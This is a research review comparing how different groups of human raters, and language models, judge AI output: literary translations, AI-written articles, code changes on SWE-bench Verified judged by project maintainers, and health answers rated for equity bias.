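After a day's break, the readers compared the same texts side by side in passages of about 300 words. They now preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 judgements (68%), and highlighted more than twice as much poor wording in the machine's version. As with Zhang's students, closer comparison revealed a difference that had been hard to see from a general impression. But the readers saw only the English, so they could judge how well it read but not whether it was faithful to the original.

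Language models used as judges can have the opposite preference. *Creativity Bias* (Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas, 2026) compared GPT-5.2's error marking with that of professional literary translators. The model marked fewer errors than the professionals in machine translations and more in human ones, and it treated some creative solutions as mistakes. A creative solution might be the Catalan translator's rendering of "had emerged from her book" to say that the character had lifted her head, where the machine translation kept closer to the English.

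Like the crowd workers who disliked the German paraphrase, the model seems to have penalised translations for being free. However, the study used only six extracts of fewer than 200 words each, and the professionals who marked the errors had also produced the human translations, so they may have been more lenient towards choices like their own.

The dispute over parity has moved on to literature. In WMT's 2025 results, the best systems matched human translators of literary texts in several languages. Gerrits and colleagues object that those texts came from a fan fiction website, where the writing may differ a good deal from published literature.

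### When models agree with people better than people do

If human raters disagree this much, a model's scores can match each rater's more closely than the raters' scores match each other. Suppose each person's score is the translation's true quality plus an independent personal error, and that both vary by the same amount. Two people's scores would then have a correlation of 0.5, while a rater with no personal error would have a correlation of about 0.71 with each of them. An imperfect model can also have this advantage if it is more consistent than the people, as Goldberg's formulas were more consistent than the clinicians they imitated.

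Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared how well models agree with human raters to how well the raters agree with each other. In one data set, raters highlighted errors and gave each translation an overall score, across 44 combinations of language pair and text type. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of four models, agreed with the raters significantly better than they agreed with each other in 8 combinations and significantly worse in 20. The other three models beat human agreement in 3 to 6 combinations. Newer models may do better than these four.

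A model may do better than human raters in such a comparison only because the raters did poorly. In a second data set, two rounds of human scores for English-to-Hindi and English-to-Thai translations showed almost no agreement or even negative agreement. Gemini agreed with one round much more than with the other, which suggests a problem in one of them. Almaghout and colleagues propose using models to find such problems, and warn against concluding that a model can replace unreliable raters.

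The human raters and the models disagreed most strikingly over Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and the human raters consistently gave these zero. All the models scored them highly because the meaning was accurate, even though the models' instructions said to give zero for the wrong variety of a language. These translations resemble the turning schedule that was correct on paper but useless on the ward. The models were also much worse than people at finding the minor errors that other people had marked, though the gap was smaller for major errors. Minor errors matter more as systems improve, because good translations may differ mainly in their minor errors.

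### Training, practice and knowledge of the subject

Professional translators usually have both training and practice, so their advantage over crowd workers can't show which of the two matters. Professionals may also take more care because rating is closer to their normal work. Zhang's students had some training and presumably much less practice, but there were only four of them. A better test would compare recent translation graduates with people who have translated for years without a qualification. Researchers currently tend to hire people with both training and practice. *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026) used "bilingual language specialists" and cited Freitag and colleagues as the reason for avoiding crowd workers.

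Knowing the subject of a text can matter as much as knowing how to translate. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had two groups correct the same French machine translations of English research abstracts on language technology. One group was made up of experts in that field, and the other was four people from translation and linguistics, including students and professors. Across 24 texts, the experts changed 81% of the passages with machine errors and corrected 72% successfully. The translators changed 63% and corrected 54% successfully.

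The two groups left different errors behind. The translators missed more mistakes in technical terms, leaving 2.6 per text, compared with the experts' 1.6. Errors of meaning, such as omissions, made up a larger share of the errors in the experts' versions. This is some evidence that the two groups' skills complement each other, although nobody tested whether an expert and a translator together would catch more errors than two experts.

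The experts may have done better partly because they were more willing to make changes. They altered passages that were already correct 132 times, compared with 75 times for the translators. Translators learn to make only necessary changes when they correct machine output, which should reduce both the errors they fix and the unnecessary changes they make. The researchers also encouraged the experts to work on their own abstracts. Those who did knew what the original was supposed to mean, an advantage few raters of AI output have.

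## AI-written text judged by linguists and by heavy users of language models

Some researchers have asked people to decide whether a person or a language model wrote a text. This task is useful for studying heavy users because it depends more on knowing how models write than on knowing the subject. Linguists who review for leading journals did badly in one well-known study, and freelancers who use models for writing work did very well in another. The two studies gave people quite different tasks, so the results don't clearly show that practice matters more than credentials.

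### Linguists judging research abstracts

Casal and Kessler (2023), in *Can linguists distinguish between ChatGPT/AI and human writing?*, recruited 72 reviewers from the editorial boards of the top 30 journals in applied linguistics. Most were professors, and 22 had reviewed at least ten papers in the previous year. Each reviewer read four abstracts from a set of eight. Researchers wrote four of the eight for articles published in 2021 or 2022. GPT-4 wrote the other four by summarising each part of the same articles and then turning the summaries into an abstract.

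The linguists correctly identified whether a human or an AI wrote an abstract 38.9% of the time. They did better with human abstracts (44.1%) than with AI ones (33.7%), and nobody got all four right. Casal and Kessler counted "not sure" answers as wrong, so an overall score below 50% doesn't necessarily mean the linguists did worse than guessing. Someone who chose "not sure" for 22% of the abstracts and guessed on the rest would also score about 39%.

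In interviews, seven of the reviewers gave ten kinds of reason for their answers. They mostly attributed good writing to people and bad writing to AI. Their most common reason was the abstract's coherence, but judgements based on it were right in only 2 of 9 cases. Judgements based on specific detail were right in 2 of 7 cases, and those based on the author's "voice" in 1 of 5. One reviewer thought an abstract written by GPT-4 showed an author's style. Another took the mention of a particular university as a sign of a human author, although GPT-4 was working from real articles and could easily have picked up such details from them.

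These counts are tiny. They do fit the earlier prediction that cues learned from human writing would mislead people about a model's.

### Freelancers judging magazine and news articles

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer hired nine freelancers through Upwork for their 2025 paper, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*. Each batch contained 60 non-fiction articles, half from American publications such as the *New York Times* and half written by a model from the same titles and subtitles. The freelancers labelled each article as human-written or AI-written, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their choice in a paragraph, without being told which answers were right.

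GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch. The four freelancers who didn't use models for writing detected 56.7% of these articles, with a false-alarm rate of about 52%. The other five, who used models for writing or editing, detected 92.7%, with a false-alarm rate of 3.3%. These rates give a d′ of about 0.1 for the first group and 3.3 for the second. The first group was nearly as confident, with an average rating of 4.03 compared with 4.39.

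Three of the four low scorers worked as writers, editors or tutors, and one of them had the highest qualification of all nine freelancers. The fourth worked in finance and used ChatGPT and other models every day. In this very small sample, neither working with text nor using models daily was enough for a high score. The five heavy users all worked with text and also used models, two of them daily and three weekly.

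The heavy users then judged four more batches. The table gives each person's detection rate, with the false-alarm rate in brackets, both as percentages.

| Batch | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | User 5 | Majority of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.7 (3.3) | 96.7 (0) | 86.7 (6.7) | 90.0 (6.7) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 (0) | 80.0 (30) | 100 (0) | 96.7 (13.3) | 93.3 (6.7) | 100 (0) |
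| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100 (0) | 86.7 (10) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (10) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (0) |
| o1-pro | 96.7 (6.7) | 90.0 (10) | 16.7 (0) | 100 (0) | 93.3 (0) | 96.7 (0) |
| o1-pro, disguised | 90.0 (23.3) | 86.7 (10) | 0 (3.3) | 100 (0) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (0) |

For the third batch, GPT-4o reworded its own articles sentence by sentence. OpenAI released o1-pro, which reasons at length before it answers, while the study was under way. For the last batch, Russell and colleagues gave o1-pro a list of the clues the heavy users looked for and told it to avoid them. The majority vote was still wrong on only one of the 300 articles, an o1-pro piece about a telescope that might find a hidden planet.

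### What the heavy users noticed

The people who didn't use models for writing treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the heavy users knew which words models overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial". Like the linguists, the first group also expected people to write more grammatically than models, but the heavy users had learned that people make more mistakes. When the first group mistook human writing for AI writing, it was often because the tone was neutral.

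The heavy users mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. They also noticed tidy, optimistic endings and quotations from experts who all sounded the same. Each had favourite clues. Only one remarked on the names, although an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. This variety helps explain why the vote did so well, since an article that lacked one person's clues often contained another's.

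The freelancers may have learned these clues on the job, under fairly good conditions. An editor who is paid to fix ChatGPT's prose knows where it came from, and reads plenty of human prose too. Someone who only asks a model questions has less reason to study its sentences. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers tried to tell which of two texts a person had written. Those who learned the answer after each pair improved significantly. The published version, *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, adds that previous time spent with AI made a negligible difference. This suggests that "heavy use" describes the freelancers' experience too loosely.

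### Loss of skill when the model changed

Heavy user 3 detected 93.3% of the paraphrased articles, then 16.7% of o1-pro's articles and none of the disguised ones. This person had started to treat contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used them often. They had not mentioned formality in any of their explanations for the second and third batches, but they did in two thirds of those for o1-pro.

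A rater working alone could easily miss such a collapse. Heavy user 3 still labelled 48% of the last batch correctly, because half the articles were human-written and this rater almost never mistook those for AI text. The group's average confidence was little sign of the drop, since it fell only from 4.48 for the paraphrased articles to 4.21 for o1-pro's.

Heavy user 2, who had never used Claude, had trouble with its articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in that batch as AI-written. This person relied heavily on vocabulary, and Claude overused different words. Three others had never used Claude either, but they detected at least 96.7% of its articles.

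Most of this doesn't show up in the majority vote. The five people's average detection rate was about 94% for the second and third batches, 79% for o1-pro and 74% for the disguised articles. A majority vote of five can still be correct when one or two people fail, provided the others nearly always agree. If a new model had fooled three of them in the same way, the vote would have missed almost all of that model's articles.

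Detection software can also become less accurate. Pangram, a commercial detector, matched the heavy users' vote in 2025. In *SnapJudge* (2026), a later version flagged at most a quarter of the proofs and prose passages that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had written in the style of scientific papers. Pangram does much better on other material. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that Pangram 4.1 detected 97% of fully AI-written texts across 24 collections of essays, news, fiction and other writing.

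It is uncertain how well heavy users would do with the models of late 2026, because recent studies have mostly recruited people by profession or language. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, in which lecturers, clinicians and journal reviewers mostly scored close to chance. Only 2 of the 24 results for text were reliably above chance. However, Ramos used the number of raters as the sample size, regardless of how many texts each one read, so two people who assessed applications to a physical therapy course did not count as reliably above chance even though they were 97% and 99% accurate.

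### Whether the comparison is fair

The linguists had a harder task than the freelancers in several ways. They read abstracts, which are short and formulaic, while the freelancers' AI articles averaged roughly 600 to 800 words, which left more room for clues. GPT-4 was summarising real studies, whereas the models that wrote the articles had to invent experts and quotations. The linguists also spent about 15 minutes on the whole survey, while the freelancers spent five to eight minutes on each article and had to justify every answer.

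Other specialists also seem to find abstracts difficult to judge. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a survey in which reviewers in human–computer interaction didn't do significantly better than chance at telling AI-written abstracts from human ones. By contrast, *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* reports that experts in medicine and in the humanities could both identify ChatGPT's essays when they saw one alongside a student's. So the linguists may have scored low mainly because abstracts are hard to judge.

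Casal and Kessler generated their abstracts in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, so hardly anyone could have had long experience of its prose. They did not group the linguists by how much each had used ChatGPT. A linguist who had edited its writing every day for two years might do as well as the freelancers.

Russell and colleagues also selected their heavy users for accuracy. After one freelancer did almost perfectly in a pilot, they looked for others with a similar background. They gave a short test on difficult articles to ten people who edited AI text and used models often. Five passed, and four of those labeled at least 90% of the first batch correctly. These four and the first freelancer made up the five heavy users, so their results show how accurately people can detect AI text, and an editor hired at random would probably do worse.

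Selection alone doesn't explain the result. Four of the five had to do well on the first batch to be in the study, so luck may have raised their scores on it. But the average detection rate did not fall on the next two batches, which were not used for selection. The comparison within this study is also much stronger than the one with the linguists, because both groups judged the same first 60 articles, although it is limited by having only four people in the low-scoring group.

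### How much a written guide could pass on

Russell and colleagues paid each heavy user $45 for a list of clues, compiled the lists into a guide, and gave it to GPT-4o with instructions to reason through each article before deciding. Across all five batches, the guide raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 42% to 78%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 2% to 10.7%. GPT-4o's ability to tell AI-written from human-written articles, measured by d′, therefore rose only from about 1.9 to 2.0. The guide mostly made GPT-4o more likely to label articles AI-written. With the guide, a second model, o1, became more cautious about applying that label and caught fewer of the articles by Claude and o1-pro.

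With the guide, GPT-4o detected between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first four batches, but only one of the 30 disguised ones. That test was bound to be hard, because o1-pro had used the same guide to write them. Four of the five heavy users still caught at least 87% of the disguised articles, even though o1-pro had tried to remove the clues they had listed. They noticed that it now named real people but kept giving them titles such as "Dr.", and that some of its word choices were odd. They could usually explain what gave an article away, but one wrote that an article felt slightly artificial but offered no clear clue.

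This is a modest example of tacit knowledge. GPT-4o had the guide but couldn't apply it to the disguised articles, like Ryle's chess player who memorizes maxims and still plays badly. Written advice hasn't helped people much either. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) describes an experiment in which guidelines and worked examples raised untrained raters' accuracy on GPT-3's writing to only 55%.

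Lists of clues also go out of date. The guide gave "delve" as a typical AI word. According to TechRadar's *The disguise becomes part of the answer key*, in one survey of research abstracts the word appeared in 2.75% of those from 2024 and 0.12% of those from part of 2026.

Newer models no longer need such a guide. Desai and colleagues, who include all three members of the 2025 team, gave models a single text and a simple prompt. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o identified who wrote the prose with 55% accuracy, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so with 94%. In a larger test, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written texts. A company that only wants to know whether a model wrote something now has little reason to hire heavy users.

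### Recognising AI text and finding false claims

People who check AI output usually already know that a model wrote it, and recognising its style doesn't help them find which sentence is wrong. In the earlier example of the patient on heparin, the remark about every patient's journey is recognisable as a model's writing, but the mistaken recommendation of vitamin K reads like any other medical advice.

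Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy, and only 7% of the heavy users' explanations mentioned it. In one of these, the user noticed that an article wrongly treated "quad axel" as another name for a backflip, but catching the error took some knowledge of skating.

The skills of recognizing AI-written text and catching its errors probably overlap most for invented sources. A heavy user who has seen the name Dr. Emily Carter in a dozen unrelated articles will doubt that she exists, and an invented expert is both a stylistic habit of AI-written text and a factual error. To measure the overlap, researchers would have to plant false claims in AI-written text and compare how many are caught by people who edit such text for a living and by equally qualified people who don't.

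People who can recognise AI writing may do so only when someone asks them to look for it. In *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI*, Molnar describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 Americans judged the senders of AI-written messages, such as an apology. Those who were told nothing about the source generally assumed a person had written the message. PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* reports that participants who often sent AI-written messages themselves were no more suspicious than the rest.

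## AI-written code judged by automated tests and by project maintainers

People can check AI-written code by running it, which they can't do with an essay or a translation. Programmers write automated tests that run the code and compare its results with the correct ones. AI companies use these tests to score models without anyone reading the code. Project maintainers do read proposed changes, and they often reject ones that pass the tests. Some of their reasons would occur to any good engineer, while others depend on knowing the project.

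In an open-source project, anyone can propose a change by submitting a *pull request*, a set of edits with a description. A *maintainer* helps run the project, reviews pull requests, and decides which ones to merge into the code everybody uses. Maintainers are practitioners who need no degree or licence for the job.

### How SWE-bench Verified scores a change

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 Python projects. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes how the benchmark's makers started from pull requests that maintainers had merged to fix a reported problem. Each pull request also had to change a test file, and at least one test had to fail before the fix and pass after it.

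According to Epoch AI, the model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, then writes its own fix. It succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do. The first set checks that the model solved the problem, and the second checks that it didn't break anything else.

Ninety-three professional developers vetted the tasks, but some of the tests are still too weak. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests and found 26 tasks where faulty code had passed the original tests. Of the 584 AI-written changes that had passed on those tasks, 92 were wrong. One task asked for a curve-fitting function that could handle missing data. The original test left gaps in both the x and y values, and one AI-written version passed it but crashed when only the x values had gaps.

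Other tests are too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks (16% of the benchmark), had tests that rejected working code.

### The maintainers' verdicts

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study comparing these tests with maintainers' decisions. It recruited four maintainers: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the benchmark's tasks, of which 265 changes had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The changes were written by five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

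The maintainers said whether they would merge each change or ask for revisions, and gave their main reason. They also reviewed 47 of the original human-written fixes without being told which changes came from people. They accepted 68% of these fixes, although their projects had merged all 47.

METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%, meaning that they accepted its changes half as often as the human fixes. After this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the test score. Without it, the gap was about 35 points.

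Together, the two gaps imply that maintainers accepted slightly under 40% of the changes that passed the tests, a little under 60% of their acceptance rate for human-written changes. METR says that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing changes, even allowing for noise in their decisions. By a rougher estimate, under the tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of success on tasks that take a person 50 minutes, but under maintainer review that fell to tasks that take 8 minutes.

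The correction treats the rejected human fixes as mistakes by the maintainers and assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written changes at the same rate. It doesn't account for bad changes that maintainers accept. If they accepted 10% of bad changes, the share of test-passing changes that deserved merging would be about 50% instead of 57%.

The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 fixes. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted could have an adjusted score anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

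It isn't clear why the maintainers turned down a third of the human-written fixes their own projects had merged. Standards may have changed, or a different maintainer may have made the original decision after a long discussion. Most of the objections were probably minor, since the maintainers judged these fixes to be 90% of the way to a mergeable change on average. The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments was similar when METR counted test-passing changes as successes if they were more than 80% of the way there.

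Tests that reject working code could make the gap look too large, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. The 31 failed changes covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers found a valid change for only one of those tasks. OpenAI's audit suggests that the problem is more common. But even if the models had written working code for all of the 16% of tasks with overly strict tests, and maintainers had accepted it as often as they accepted changes that passed the tests, the gap would still be about 15 points.

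### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers sorted their rejections into three main groups. Some changes failed at their core function, because they didn't solve the reported problem or had bugs. Others solved the problem but broke other code. A third group had poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's standards.

A competent engineer from outside the project could find many of the functional errors by reading the problem description and trying a few more inputs. GPT-4o's extra tests exposed such errors, and the two researchers who confirmed them had experience in software testing but did not maintain the projects. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that functional errors accounted for "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections. So part of the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions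 comes from weak tests, not from special knowledge of the project.

Whether a change will break other code is harder for an outsider to foresee. The project's existing tests catch some of these failures, but a maintainer is more likely to know which distant parts of the code, or which users, rely on the part that changed.

A case from Django, a web framework, shows how much a project's history can matter. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix for duplicate database results that passed every test, but that developers later withdrew because it didn't work properly with PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The problem stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose one that differed from the withdrawn fix. An AI agent running on Gemini 3 Pro then produced the same kind of fix that Django had withdrawn, and it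 passed the benchmark's tests. A maintainer who remembered the episode would reject it at once, though an outsider who knew PostgreSQL well might too.

Any experienced programmer can spot some of the problems in the code quality group, such as a needlessly long function. Others, such as a breach of a local convention, can be recognized only by someone who knows the project or has read its guidelines. METR didn't separate the two kinds, so its results can't show how many rejections required knowledge of the project.

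These objections matter because poor code can cause trouble later. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, gave AI agents follow-up tasks on human-written and agent-written code that did the same job. The agents usually solved fewer tasks when they built on agent-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Standard measures of code complexity mostly didn't explain the gap. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted it better, and a careful reviewer could notice these differences. The study didn't test whether people also had more trouble with the agents' code.

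Maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes shifted as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more functional errors in its test-passing changes. With Claude Opus 4, many changes that would previously have failed the tests passed them and had only quality problems. If this continues, maintainers' knowledge of their own project could account for more of the problems they catch that tests miss.

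### The missing comparison with outside engineers

Each model had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable changes. It thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human fixes. The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the models, and the models it tested are now well behind the best.

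The study is also limited as a guide to choosing raters. It compares maintainers with tests, and no group of skilled engineers from outside the projects reviewed the same changes, so it can't show whether maintainers catch more than credentialed outsiders would.

The study also had too few maintainers to distinguish differences between projects from differences between reviewers. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest may have unusually demanding standards, or its one reviewer may have been strict.

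Outside engineers have checked the tests themselves. After dropping SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, and five experienced software engineers reviewed each one. They marked 249 as broken, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, marked 200.

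The engineers were especially likely to object that tests covered too little. They chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. This suggests that outsiders can spot gaps in a project's tests, at least when they can see the accepted fix. Disagreements went to a further review, but some of the engineers' extra flags could still be false alarms. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

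Years of experience may not be a reliable basis for choosing outside reviewers. In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. This fits the weak link between years of experience and accuracy among clinicians, although a study of 30 people could easily miss a modest benefit.

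The developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of them may simply have been more inclined to report problems.

More specific experience may better predict who will catch errors. An analysis of about 159,000 code reviews in the Chromium browser project found fewer vulnerabilities in files whose reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. These reviewers weren't assigned at random, so their experience may not be the cause.

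Reviewers' focus also strongly affects what they find. In an experiment described in *Less is More* (2022), developers reviewed code containing two vulnerabilities. Among those given no security instructions, 3% found the first and 21% found the second. Among those told to look for security problems, about 46% found the first and 62% found the second. One participant admitted concentrating on structure and readability instead of security.

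The same could be true of the maintainers. METR told them that the changes had passed automated tests, which may have led them to spend less time looking for bugs and more on quality. An outside group would need the same instructions for a fair comparison.

### Unwritten rules and tacit knowledge

A maintainer who rejects a change for reasons an outsider would miss may be relying on tacit knowledge, on a simple rule that nobody wrote down, or on a rule written down where few contributors look. Researchers have recently started turning such rules into explicit checks, which gives some idea of how much of maintainers' knowledge can be put into words.

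Much of what maintainers expect is already in their projects' documentation. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, used a language model to extract 1,759 rules from the contributor guidelines of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They turned 823 of these rules into automatic checks and found that AI agents broke 43.1% of the rules that applied to their work. The agents were told where to find the guidelines, but in 71% of runs they didn't try to open them.

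Dang and colleagues then gave the agents a file listing the rules. The table shows how often the agents followed each of several kinds of rule, averaged over four models in one of the two agent systems tested.

| Kind of rule | Agents had to look up the guidelines | Agents had a list of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Tests and test style | 71.0% | 74.6% |
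| Commit conventions | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Documentation | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Use of AI tools | 20.6% | 30.7% |

The list helped most with commit conventions, the often arbitrary rules for how contributors label and describe their edits. For example, Django requires an issue number in the description, while Flask, another web framework, forbids one. General skill doesn't help with such rules, but an outsider could learn them in seconds.

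Agents already followed most of the style rules without the list, presumably because many projects have similar ones. Dang and colleagues found that only 1.5% of the 823 rules resembled a rule in another project, but they measured resemblance by shared words, so they would have missed similar rules worded differently.

Other rules appear only in discussions of particular changes. In one pull request to Pydantic, a library for checking data, the contributor's first version worked but altered an interface that other people's programs relied on. A reviewer suggested adding a new option instead. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned comments like this into 303 tasks, each with a functional test and a test of the reviewer's requirement. Four models were told the requirements and produced 644 changes that passed the functional test, but 221 of these failed the requirement test.

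Stating the requirement raised the share of GPT-5.5's working changes that met it from 54.6% to 70.5%, cutting violations by about a third. More than half met the requirement even when it wasn't stated, so some of what reviewers ask for is probably ordinary good practice that a skilled outsider would also expect.

The remaining violations don't measure tacit knowledge, because agents sometimes break even simple rules they have just read, and a human engineer with the same list might do much better. The researchers also chose rules they could check. He et al. filtered out vague comments, and Dang et al. dropped more than half of the rules they had extracted, including subjective ones and recommendations. About 64% of their finished checks only approximate the written rule.

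Yu, Wang and their team took rules from past review discussions, kept those that a test can't easily express, and linked 1,787 rules to 495 tasks. Three language models voted on whether changes followed the rules. Agents followed all the applicable rules in only a third to a half of their changes, and changes that passed the tests were hardly more likely to do so than changes that failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell from 37% to 31% when it received the relevant rules and revised its work. The team acknowledges that its method may miss tacit or undocumented decisions, since it can only find what reviewers wrote.

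They also noticed that some human-written fixes that maintainers had merged didn't fully follow the extracted rules. The maintainers may have missed these violations, or they may have known that the rule wasn't worth enforcing in that case. If they knew, an outsider applying the complete list would wrongly reject some good changes. Judging when a rule matters is closer to Ryle's know-how than remembering the rule is, and none of these benchmarks measures how well maintainers make that judgment.

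## Health answers judged by physicians, equity specialists and the public

METR recruited only maintainers to review AI-written code, so its study couldn't show what outsiders would have caught. In several studies of health advice, people with different backgrounds judged the same AI answers. But researchers can't test a health answer by running it, as they can with code, and most of these studies have no independent record of which answers were wrong.

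The most detailed comparison comes from *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024). The team, most of whom worked at Google, collected 17,099 ratings of answers from Google's medical language model, Med-PaLM 2. The raters looked for bias towards groups of people, not for medical errors in general.

### The raters and the questions

Eleven of the raters were physicians in the US, the UK and India who had practised general, family, internal or emergency medicine for 6 to 20 years. Nine were specialists in health equity, the study of unfair and avoidable differences in health. These specialists needed an advanced degree and either research or practical experience in equity. Their fields included social work, epidemiology and podiatry. Five of the nine also had medical training, so medical training doesn't cleanly separate the two groups.

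The third group was 262 members of the public with no professional training in medicine or health equity. A survey company recruited them from US panels to match the country's mix of ages and ethnic backgrounds. Each rated three answers and typically took 13 minutes in total, or more than four minutes per answer. The professionals each rated hundreds of items and typically spent just over a minute on each.

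Raters said whether an answer contained significant, minor or no bias, and could then choose from six kinds of bias. An answer could be inaccurate for some groups, for example by saying that young people weren't at risk of joint disease. It could also leave out some groups' experiences, use stereotypes, ignore social causes of poor health, fail to challenge a prejudiced question, or lead to some people being denied care or information.

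The physicians and equity specialists rated answers to seven new sets of questions designed to provoke bias. Both groups and the public rated answers to a shared set of 240 questions. Of these, 140 were ordinary medical questions and 100 came from one of the seven sets, which included questions such as how to detect breast cancer in gay men.

### What each group flagged

All three groups rated 238 of the answers. By majority vote, the equity specialists reported bias in these answers almost three times as often as the physicians did, and the public reported it most often.

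| | Physicians | Equity specialists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters in the study | 11 | 9 | 262 |
| Individual ratings that reported bias | 7.8% | 22.0% | 42.9% |
| Answers flagged by majority vote | 4 | 19 | 50 |

The difference between the two professional groups disappeared on the new sets, where physicians reported bias in 14.1% of ratings and specialists in 12.6%. The specialists were therefore not stricter in general. Some of the change may come from individual raters. One physician rated 96 items and another 3,006, and the specialists' totals ranged from 39 to 2,783, so a single strict or lenient rater could have changed a group's rate substantially.

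In answers about US health disparities, a subject close to their own field, the specialists reported more inaccuracy and more neglect of some groups' experiences than the physicians did. The physicians reported more bias than the specialists in answers to two other sets of questions, both overall and for several of the six kinds of bias. One set contained everyday health questions, and Med-PaLM 2 had written the other by varying questions it had previously answered badly.

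Raters also judged pairs of questions that differed only in a detail such as the patient's race or location. On the pairs written by people, physicians reported bias in 12.7% of ratings and equity specialists in 18.3%. The specialists reported every kind of bias except inaccuracy at least as often as the physicians did, although most of the differences could be due to chance.

Physicians and equity specialists differed most clearly when they compared two models' answers to the same everyday question. Physicians thought one answer was more biased in 4% of cases, compared with 21% for the specialists. The specialists nearly always favoured Med-PaLM 2 over its predecessor, Med-PaLM, and often gave inclusiveness as the reason. Either they noticed differences that the physicians missed, or they were more willing to call a small difference bias.

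### A false claim that most of the experts passed

Researchers knew what to look for in the answers to nine further questions. Four physicians had written these questions for an earlier study, basing them partly on false beliefs about race known to exist among medical students and junior doctors. Five physicians and five equity specialists rated each answer.

Med-PaLM 2 answered a question about skin thickness with the claim that Black people tend to have thicker skin than white people, and that this protects them from the sun. Pfohl and colleagues class this as a misconception. Only one physician and one equity specialist flagged it. The older Med-PaLM gave the correct answer, that skin thickness isn't related to skin colour. When the five equity specialists compared the two answers, two judged the false one less biased and only one favoured the correct one.

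Most raters also found no bias in answers that recommended adjusting kidney function estimates for race, although newer formulas leave race out. At most three of the five raters in either group flagged any one answer to the nine questions.

The raters may have missed these errors because they had learned the same false or outdated ideas in training. If so, adding more people with that training wouldn't help much. Dermatology was not among the physicians' listed fields, and a dermatologist might well have caught the first error. Pfohl and colleagues also suggest that raters may have been tired or had too many concepts to keep in mind. The task could have contributed too, since someone looking for prejudice may not check a neutrally worded claim about anatomy.

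### Why the study can't say who was right

Nobody had independently established which of the 240 shared answers were biased, so Pfohl and colleagues couldn't calculate detection or false-alarm rates. Without those rates, they couldn't tell whether a group was perceptive or oversensitive.

At their groups' average rates, one physician reading all 240 answers would flag about 19 as biased, and one equity specialist would flag about 53. If 24 answers were biased, at least 29 of the specialist's flags would be false alarms. If 80 were biased, the physician would miss at least 61 and the specialist at least 27.

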